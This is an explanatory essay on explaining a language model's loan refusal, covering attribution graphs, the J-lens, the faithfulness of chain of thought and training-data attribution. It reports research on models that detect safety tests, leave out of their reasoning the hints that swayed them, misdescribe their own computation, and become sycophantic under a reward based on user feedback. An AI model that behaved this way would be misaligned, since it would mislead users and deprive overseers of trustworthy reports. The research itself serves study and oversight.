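In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose that developers should choose the most concise of the competing explanations that are faithful enough. They require each description to contain enough detail to reconstruct what the component does, which rules out empty answers such as "a mathematical function". The rule is sensible, but conciseness depends partly on who is reading, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the options to one explanation in their experiments.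 They ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node.

For some purposes, the developer doesn't have to choose between two accounts of what a network computes. One account of a loan network might be that it refuses people who have moved often and have a new job, and another that it refuses everyone except those who are settled or have been in their job for years. If "settled" just means "has not moved often", and a job is either new or long-held, the two accounts describe refusing exactly the same people, and an applicant would get the same advice from both. They differ only about what happens when someone changes a value inside the network, which matters to an engineer who wants to repair it.

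Méloux and colleagues discuss this practical defence. In an earlier dispute, critics warned that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a misleading picture of how the network works. The defenders replied that they could still use their explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. By that standard, the Texas swap is useful even if Haiku has other routes to Austin or another researcher would divide up the features differently. If an engineer suppresses a feature for frequent moves and the refusals stop across a few hundred forms, the engineer has learned something true about the network, even without a complete account of it.

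Ruling out a factor with a graph is harder. If the lender wants to say that the applicant's nationality played no part, a graph with no nationality feature doesn't establish that, because the influence could run through an error node, through attention or through a feature with a misleading label. Running the form again with a different nationality would be a better test.

### Same meaning, different features

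A useful account should also hold when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five small open models with two kinds of substitute. Transcoders imitate the output of an MLP, as in the graphs above, but here each covers one layer. Sparse autoencoders break the residual stream into features and reconstruct it from them.

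In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for "culture" in the laboratory sense. When the wording changes slightly, the most active features are about workplace culture instead. Someone who screened requests using the laboratory features would block the original sentence but let the paraphrase through.

To measure the effect, they looked for paraphrases that changed the 20 most active features, and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. These are some of their averages across layers:

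| Model and substitute | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.13 means that only four or five of the 20 features stayed the same. The transcoder was steadier on GPT-2, and the autoencoder was steadier on Gemma 2. A more thorough search could find paraphrases that lower these scores further.

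Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between each substitute and the real calculation. They defined a region containing a sentence and all the versions of it made by swapping in synonyms, then used verification software to prove an upper limit on the gap anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, both the proven limit and the largest gap found by direct search grew in the later layers, so the software's overestimation can't account for the whole increase. The region also includes points between synonyms that correspond to no real word, so the proven limit may exceed the gap on any actual sentence.

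Retraining one GPT-2 autoencoder with this limit as part of the training goal lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive a rewording. The researchers attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token on 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

This somewhat weakens the paper's main finding. The test depends on the model computing roughly the same thing for both versions of a sentence, so that a faithful substitute should keep its leading features. If the model itself reacts differently to the paraphrase, new features may accurately reflect that difference. The low scores therefore combine errors in the substitute with the model's own sensitivity to rewording. The models were also small, and the verification covered one layer at a time.

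The patched graphs of Ameisen and colleagues match the real model's output on the prompt each was built for, so these results don't show that a graph of one refusal is wrong. Ladner and Althoff object that patching each prompt separately partly defeats the purpose of finding the general mechanism. A developer can check for this problem by rewording the applicant's free-text answers and tracing the decision again. If the model still refuses but the leading features have changed, the labels from the first trace are a poor basis for an explanation.

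### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

A newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes its labels from the model's own vocabulary, which removes some of the guesswork. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the method and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens converts the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, next or later in the text.

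The method relies on the fact that a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the residual stream at the final layer by an amount that calculus can supply. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and over the present and later positions in each text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

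Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same or a later position, and $W_U$ is the table of numbers that turns the final residual stream into logits. Averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from how the model uses it in one particular text.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the list of words read from the model's internal activity contained "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output.

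The researchers also tested whether the listed words influenced the model's answers. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before it answered. When they swapped the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". For a stricter test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Swapping the remainder had no effect when they prevented it from influencing the J-lens directions.

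A developer can use the lens to find candidate causes quickly. If "unstable" ranks high while the model reads the applicant's addresses, the developer can suppress that direction and see whether the refusal remains. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" on the list, which suggests that the model had detected the test. Suppressing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared, so a model may pass a test partly because it represents the situation as a test.

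A missing word is much weaker evidence, because a model can use a fact without being ready to output the word for it. The researchers showed Sonnet a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared on the list. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the word appeared at three positions in the same passage. A network could likewise count frequent moves against an applicant without any word for moving appearing in the lens.

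The lens also misses much of the network's activity, and the part it captures never accounted for more than 10% of the total variation. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI platform Hugging Face, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences.

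### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, from a "pragmatic" one, which aims at interventions that improve safety on measurable tasks. They also describe four other approaches, including studying how mechanisms form during training and using automated tools to find them. Some groups avoid part of the problem by training networks that are easier to understand.

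A pragmatic researcher can point out that the Texas swap in the Dallas experiment worked and use the same technique on a harmful behaviour. An ambitious researcher would want to know what the error nodes contain, what determines which information attention moves, and why the shortcut from Dallas exists.

The argument for the pragmatic approach is stronger when someone needs to fix a known fault, because they can test the repaired model directly. Like input attribution, the approach is weaker at showing that no fault exists. Lindsey and colleagues concede that if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because there is a good chance they would have missed the problem.

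Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many. They also describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

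If the developer traces the refusal and the tests succeed, the lender could tell the applicant that a group of features associated with frequent moves raised the probability of "refuse", and that suppressing them changed the decision on his form and on most similar ones. The lender could not rule out that other parts of the network had also counted against him.

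## Asking the system for its reasons

A developer can also ask the language model why it refused the applicant. This takes a few seconds, works on a rented model, and almost always produces a fluent answer. Checking whether the answer is true is much harder.

A model can generate reasons for a decision before or after making it. A chain of thought comes first, so the model can use it to reach the decision. When a user asks a question such as "Why did you refuse?", the decision is already in the text before the model generates an explanation. The model generates both the chain of thought and the later explanation one token at a time, and nothing in that process records the computation that produced the decision.

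Researchers often treat chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that build chain of thought into a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 also present it as a way to interpret the model. Sixteen of the 42 medical AI papers did so.

### How a model explained 36 + 59

When the developer asks for an explanation, the model's input consists of the form, the word "refuse" and the question. The model will therefore explain a refusal even if a random draw picked the word. The attention step can still bring in information that the model computed at earlier tokens, so traces of the original calculation may be available. But the model has also learned from a vast number of human explanations, so it can produce a plausible one without using those traces.

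Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's explanation of its answer with the calculation that produced it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes to that answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Separately, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

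The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described a method it did not use.

The description was partly right, because the network did combine the 6 with the 9, but the carrying it described never happened. Anyone who checked the reply would find no mistake, since the schoolbook method does give 95. The reply shows that the answer is correct, but it isn't an accurate account of how the network produced it.

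Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. Similarly, a model that has read many loan refusal letters could write a good one regardless of what led it to refuse the loan.

A correct answer doesn't make the explanation more trustworthy. Admoni and colleagues compared the prompt words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation, and found that they matched about as closely for right answers as for wrong ones. On one set of common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.186 for right answers and 0.182 for wrong ones. Explanations of the same answer also varied. When the researchers sampled five per question and scored them with LIME, the worst averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32, so a developer who asks only once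 may get one of the worse explanations.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought may help to produce the answer, so researchers test it differently, by adding a hint that pushes the model towards a particular answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they used hints such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them.

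In the usual version, the researcher first runs a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose the model picks B. The researcher runs it again with a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the case counts as a switch, and the result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

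In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models write long chains of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mention cues significantly more often than other models do.

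Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The five hints that added text to the prompt led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

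Young also scored the same texts with a second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to three other judge models:

| Hint | Switches | Claude judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
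| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The acknowledgement rate for the professor hint was 97% under the phrase search, which accepted any mention of the professor, and 54% under the Claude judge, which also required the reasoning to depend on his opinion. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as acknowledgement. The choice of judge may also partly explain why Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 while Chen and colleagues measured 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the supplier may have updated the model between the two studies.

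The hint about an earlier conversation should worry a lender most. The conversation never took place, yet models gave the answer it suggested and, according to the Claude judge, usually did not mention the hint. A note in an applicant's file saying that a colleague had already refused him might have the same effect.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword can appear in passing. A lender who saves only the reply will lose most of these references.

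### Results on newer models

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work done at Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still followed some hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, especially when the hint was wrong. The post disputes a claim in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models, that recent models no longer used hints often enough for the test to work.

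All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap came from questions that a model had got wrong once but could answer without a hint on another try. Removing those questions reduced the gap to 19 points. The models therefore left out the hint most often when the answer was right and nobody would have had reason to investigate.

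The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most, and rarely mentioned them. But outsiders see only a summary of these models' reasoning, as with the Gemini models and the newest Claude models, so a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the full reasoning. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. He could not reproduce the published DeepSeek-R1 figures. An older judge model gave an acknowledgement rate close to the one Chen and colleagues published, but a newer judge model gave a much higher rate for the same transcripts.

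### What an omission proves

If a hint changed a model's answer but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. The steps it does include may still reflect how the model reached its answer. If the model's answer to a question varies from run to run, it takes several reruns to establish that the hint caused the change.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A network does many calculations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning from three small models that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer then changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. With the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases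 for one Llama model and mostly in under 20% for the other two. So some of the reasoning that failed the hint test did affect the answer, but more often the answer stayed the same without it.

They also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. For each question, they drew 128 samples, kept the $n$ that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the $c$ that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts mentions it is

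$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, the chance that a small Gemma model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts was almost 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava take this to mean that a single answer was merely incomplete. I find this less persuasive than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its answers would reach $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 0.89. The applicant has one refusal with one chain of thought, and such a model would leave the hint out of it about 87% of the time. The result is more useful to the developer, since a few reruns may reveal an unmentioned influence. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares marking an option.

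A hint that the model doesn't mention can also influence its answer through its reasoning. Macar and colleagues had already found that hints often shift the reasoning gradually. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a forum post, describes hidden information that nudges the model's choices as it reasons, while every step stays plausible. In the loan example, a note about an earlier refusal might lead the model to call three addresses "a pattern of instability" rather than "moves for work". The refusal would then follow from the reasoning, so a developer would find no gap in the logic.

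Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts as well.

### When the answer depends on the text

A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token. On a long problem, it may have to write down intermediate results in its chain of thought so that later tokens can use them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) therefore recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. METR, which evaluates AI models, expected the text to be most informative on tasks the model can't do without it.

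Researchers gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues were simple, such as a professor's opinion. Others required calculation, such as one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text. The models could use some clues only by writing out their working. In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

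That result rests on a lenient definition. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it showed every major step, even if the model gave a false source for them. In METR's example, the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2", and a model does the sum but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. Under a stricter definition, which required the model to admit using the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. The lenient definition could be enough for someone watching for suspicious calculations, but a refused applicant needs to know where the evidence against him came from. The researchers also had to use an unnatural prompt to stop the models from ignoring the clues, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models mention the clues more often.

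They then had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether there had been a clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that did not. Its flags are less reliable when few runs use a clue. If one run in 100 did, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct flags and 376 false ones.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how much the written text affects the answer. On easy tasks the text had little effect, while on hard ones an error in it tended to carry through to the answer. Errors carried through more often in Llama than in Gemma on the same tasks, which suggests that the text starts to affect the answer as a task nears the limit of what a particular model can do. The test doesn't establish whether the text describes the network's internal calculation, because a model could solve an easy problem by a shortcut and still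 describe that shortcut correctly.

A task can also be too hard for writing to help. Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked out the square root of 0.64, and found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. They also asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily calculate. It sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the network. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. METR tested only clues that a model could reliably solve with written working, so its good results don't extend to cases like the cosine.

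How much the lender can learn from the model's chain of thought depends on the task. The model may not need written working to pick "refuse" from a one-page form, in which case the chain of thought may have no effect on the decision. If the model has to add up debts from a dozen bank statements, the sums it writes down probably do affect the decision, and a wrong total is a good clue to what went wrong. OpenAI, which relies on reading its models' chains of thought as a safety measure, reported in September 2026 that those of GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits “monitorability” has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

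### Can a model observe itself?

Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who showed that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But a model could do this without observing its own calculation, by recognising which questions are hard, much as a teacher can guess which ones a class will fail.

To test for introspection, a researcher needs to know what is happening inside the network before asking the model about it. One way is to add the network's internal direction for a concept, such as football, while the model processes an unrelated text, and then ask whether it notices anything unusual. As a control, the researcher asks the same question without adding the concept.

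Researchers need to compare trials with and without an added concept. If a model reported an intruding concept in 30 of 100 trials with one and in 28 of 100 without, its reports would not be useful evidence that it had detected the concept, however convincing they sounded. Naming the right concept is better evidence, but adding a direction for football also makes the model more likely to write the word "football". A model that mentions football and then says it noticed something may be relying on its own text. The researcher should therefore look for cases in which the model reports something unusual before it has written anything related to the concept.

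Barez and colleagues treat validating such self-reports as a separate problem. Even a model that passed the football test might be unable to report why it refused a loan, because detecting a strong, artificial disturbance is a different task from working out which of many ordinary influences tipped a decision.

Developers can also try to train a model to explain itself better. Admoni and colleagues had a model give five explanations of each answer, then trained it to prefer the one that best matched the results of an attribution method over the one that matched worst. This improved the match without making the answers less accurate, and simply training the model on the same data did not improve it as much. But they had also found that an improvement under one attribution method mostly did not appear under another, so the model may have learned to score well on the method used in training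 rather than to explain itself better.

In one of their set-ups, the original model makes the decision and the retrained copy explains it. This lets a lender improve the explanations without changing any decisions. But the copy has different weights from the model that decided, so its explanation is a prediction about another network's calculation, not a report on its own. The lender has to check it like any other prediction.

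### Testing a stated reason

Suppose the model writes out its reasoning, refuses the applicant and explains that he started his job only last month. The developer changes the start date to five years ago, leaves the rest of the form unchanged and has the model write out its reasoning many times for each version.

Say the model refuses the original form in 146 of 200 runs, or 73%, and the altered one in 140 of 200, or 70%. The standard error of the difference is

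$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

which comes to about 4.5 percentage points here. A drop of three points could easily be chance. Next the developer restores the start date and reduces the three addresses to one, and the model refuses only 70 times in 200. The address history, which the explanation never mentioned, had a large effect, and the job had little or none. A run with both changes would show whether the new job starts to matter once the addresses no longer count against him.

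The developer should also read the new explanations. Zaman and Srivastava describe tests that insert words that change the answer, then check whether the explanation reflects those words. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing an applicant was his month-old job. If it approves the form with a different address, and the new explanation presents the same job as a fresh start, the job was probably never the reason for the refusal.

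To test whether the decision depends on a particular line of the reasoning, the developer can edit that line and leave the form unchanged. If the line now reads "he has held his job for five years" and the model still refuses, the refusal may not depend on it. But the model may also have reread the form and corrected the false statement, so the developer has to check what the model wrote after the edited line.

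The developer can test whether the explanation helps anyone predict other decisions by giving a colleague the explanation and 20 altered versions of the form, and asking which ones the model will refuse. A second colleague judges the same forms without the explanation. If both predict equally well, the first learned nothing useful from the explanation about how the model decides.

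## Tracing the output back to training

If the tests show that the three addresses caused the refusal, the applicant may still ask why the network counts addresses against people. The answer lies in its training. The cause may be in the examples, such as files from loan officers who turned away people who moved often. In a language model, the cause may be a reward, because developers usually add a training stage in which the model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and the weights shift towards answers with high ratings. The cause may also be chance, such as the random numbers the weights started from.

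The source of an output's wording can differ from the training data that made the output likely. A refusal letter might repeat a sentence word for word from a template in the training data, but if ten thousand other documents contain the same sentence, training without that template would change almost nothing. An old loan file that shares no sentence with the letter may have helped teach the network to refuse. Searching for either kind of document is called training-data attribution, but the two searches use different methods.

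### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching the training data of OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. The largest of these models were trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. To avoid reading all of them for each search, the tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list would be "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". To check whether "nan" occurs, one can look it up in this list as in a dictionary.

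The tool does such a look-up from each word of the model's answer to find the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made up of the rarest tokens, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.5 seconds per answer. The computer needed 40 terabytes of fast storage but no graphics chips.

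In one case, OLMo solved a competition problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The tool found the model's line of working, which ended in 210, word for word in data from a late stage of training. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned the method from thousands of similar sums. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the retrieved documents caused the output.

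The search can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top of the results, because each new name interrupts the match.

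A lender using a supplier's model can't run this search unless the supplier gives it access to the training data. The search also can't trace a one-word decision such as "refuse", because the word occurs in countless documents.

### Counting one example slightly more

Influence functions don't depend on shared wording. They estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Training looks for weights $w$ that make the average penalty over $n$ examples small. With a little extra importance $\epsilon$ for example $z$, it would instead minimise

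$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, w) + \epsilon\, L(z, w)$$

and the weights would end up in a slightly different place. For a small $\epsilon$, calculus gives the change in the logarithm of the output's probability, per unit of $\epsilon$:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_w \log p(\text{output})^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_w L(z)$$

The last factor lists how the penalty on $z$ changes with each weight. $H$ measures how sharply the average penalty rises when the weights move, so dividing by it shrinks any move that would sharply raise the penalty on the other examples. The first factor converts the move into a change in the output. A positive score means the example made the output more likely.

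Suppose the model has a single weight, $H$ is 2, the slope of the penalty on one old loan file is −0.6, and the slope of the log-probability of "refuse" is 0.5. The influence is then −0.5 × ½ × (−0.6), or 0.15. In a training set of 1,000 files, removing this one corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of −0.001, which lowers a refusal probability of 0.62 to 0.6199, too small a change to call this file the reason the applicant was refused. Removing 100 files like it would lower the probability to about 0.611, if their effects add up.

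The formula assumes that training stopped exactly at the lowest point and that $H$ has an inverse. Real networks rarely meet either condition, and Barez and colleagues report that the original version performs poorly. Newer versions replace $H$ with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The score then estimates how the weights would shift if both they and the network's predictions had to stay close to their present values. This isn't quite the same as training from scratch without the example.

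The method can find influences that a text search can't. In one of their examples, a model translated a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text was about a pop star's career and resembled the passage only in alternating English sentences with Chinese ones, so the format presumably mattered more than the subject.

The main obstacle is size, because each training example needs a list of slopes as long as the model's list of weights. In Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, that list takes up 162 megabytes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 62.4 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights. For the larger model, a million examples would fill 62 petabytes. The paper's method combines the slopes into a few thousand numbers for each part of the network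 and keeps little more than each number's sign. This reduces the 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes, and one chip processes an example in a quarter of a second.

At that speed, a million examples take about three days. OLMo's 3.2 billion training documents would take some 25 years on one chip if each took as long as the examples in the test. Those examples came from a later and much smaller stage of training. Computing these scores also requires both the weights and the training data, so the lender can't do it for a rented model.

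### Training again without the example

Removing the suspect files and retraining may take minutes for a small loan classifier, but for a large language model, each test would cost as much as building the model.

Barez and colleagues describe datamodels, a method that reduces the number of runs by training many networks on random subsets of the data. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which examples were included, and each example's weight is its influence. TRAK, a successor that uses less computation, treats the network as approximately linear and needs only a few trained networks.

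Researchers judge the approximations similarly. They retrain the model on random subsets of the training data, then compute the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicted and the actual outputs. A score of zero means the method did no better than chance.

Heo and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2, where their compressed scores, at 384 kilobytes per example, came close to one of the uncompressed methods. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much computation, so for those they checked only that the compressed scores ranked examples much as the uncompressed ones did. On GPT-2, closer agreement with the uncompressed rankings went with better predictions of retraining, but it is an assumption that the same holds at 32 billion weights.

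Another approach differentiates through the whole training run, so it accounts for every update instead of only the final weights. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) claims that this predicts the effect of changes in the data almost exactly. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation takes about as much compute as training the model, but for a given output, one calculation covers every possible subset of the examples.

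The claim has not held up over a long training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the method to a model with 86 million weights. Over the full run, the numbers grew too large for the computer to handle, and even after a correction, the scores correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. A lender who bought a general model and briefly trained it on loan files therefore has a better chance of tracing a refusal to those files than to anything in the original training.

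Retraining is itself an imperfect measure because its results vary by chance from run to run, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Using the same random seed doesn't remove the problem, because taking out one file usually changes which examples the network sees together from then on. The methods also don't fully agree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 of them and found more agreement on which of two examples had the greater influence than on a ranking of the whole training set.

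### Running the question backwards

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output and works back to the training examples. A training example and an output are nearly interchangeable in the influence formula, so if learning a passage would make a sentence more likely, learning the sentence should make the passage more likely. The method uses this symmetry to avoid computing slopes for every training example.

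They take a sentence the model has written and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the sentence more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Then they compute the penalty on every passage $x$ of the training data under both sets of weights, $w_-$ and $w_+$, and rank the passages by

$$\big|\,L(x, w_-) - L(x, w_+)\,\big|$$

Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", a small model trained on Wikipedia summaries wrote about a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training passage came from the article "Outline of Ancient Rome" and contained those exact words. A keyword search also found a relevant article, but it did not contain the phrase.

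To compare methods, the researchers gave the original model one extra training step on the passages each method had ranked highest, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. With only the top Wikipedia passage, the change was 159% for the keyword search and 134% for the new method. With the top ten, it was 57% for the keyword search and 78% for the new method. On a second model, trained on old novels, a search by similarity of meaning did best with one, three or seven passages, and the new method did best by a wide margin with ten or more. Random passages from the novels changed the probability by 43% to 54%, so small differences on that model mean little.

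An extra step on a finished model doesn't show what a passage did during training, so Berdoz and colleagues also removed the top-ranked passages and retrained from scratch. The new model gave the sentence a higher penalty when they removed the passages their own method chose than when they removed those chosen by any rival method. They tested only four outputs this way, all from the model trained on novels.

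The method also needs two passes over the entire training data for every output, which the paper calls impractical for commercial models. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, a passage can rank high even if it made the sentence less likely. A lender who wants to know what pushed the network towards refusal would have to restore the sign.

### The part played by the seed

Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. Researchers call this multiplicity. If two networks each make the right choice between "approve" and "refuse" for 90% of applicants, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 18%.

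To find out whether the seed mattered for one applicant, the developer can train, say, 20 networks on the same files with different seeds and run his form through each. If 19 refuse him, the data and the training procedure explain the refusal well enough. If only 11 do, he was refused largely because the lender happened to use one of those 11. Resampling the lender's own network would not reveal this, because it might refuse him on all 1,000 reruns even though nine equally accurate networks would have approved him.

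The seed also changes which examples shape a network. *MathaMAGICal* ranked identical blocks of training data by their influence in runs that differed in the seed or other training settings. The rank correlation between runs was at most 0.09, so the most influential blocks in one run could not be used to predict those in another. Patterns for whole families of examples did recur. The models were small, but the result suggests that it is safer to claim that files of a certain kind taught the network to count frequent moves against a person than to claim that three particular files did.

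Some methods, including TRAK, reduce this noise by averaging over several trained networks. As with averaged SHAP scores, however, the result may not fit the lender's own network.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon found it absurdly flattering. It also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

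OpenAI published two explanations within days. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term user feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the new reward probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

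The evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery is fairly strong. The behaviour appeared with the new version, and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. However, OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and published no before-and-after measurements.

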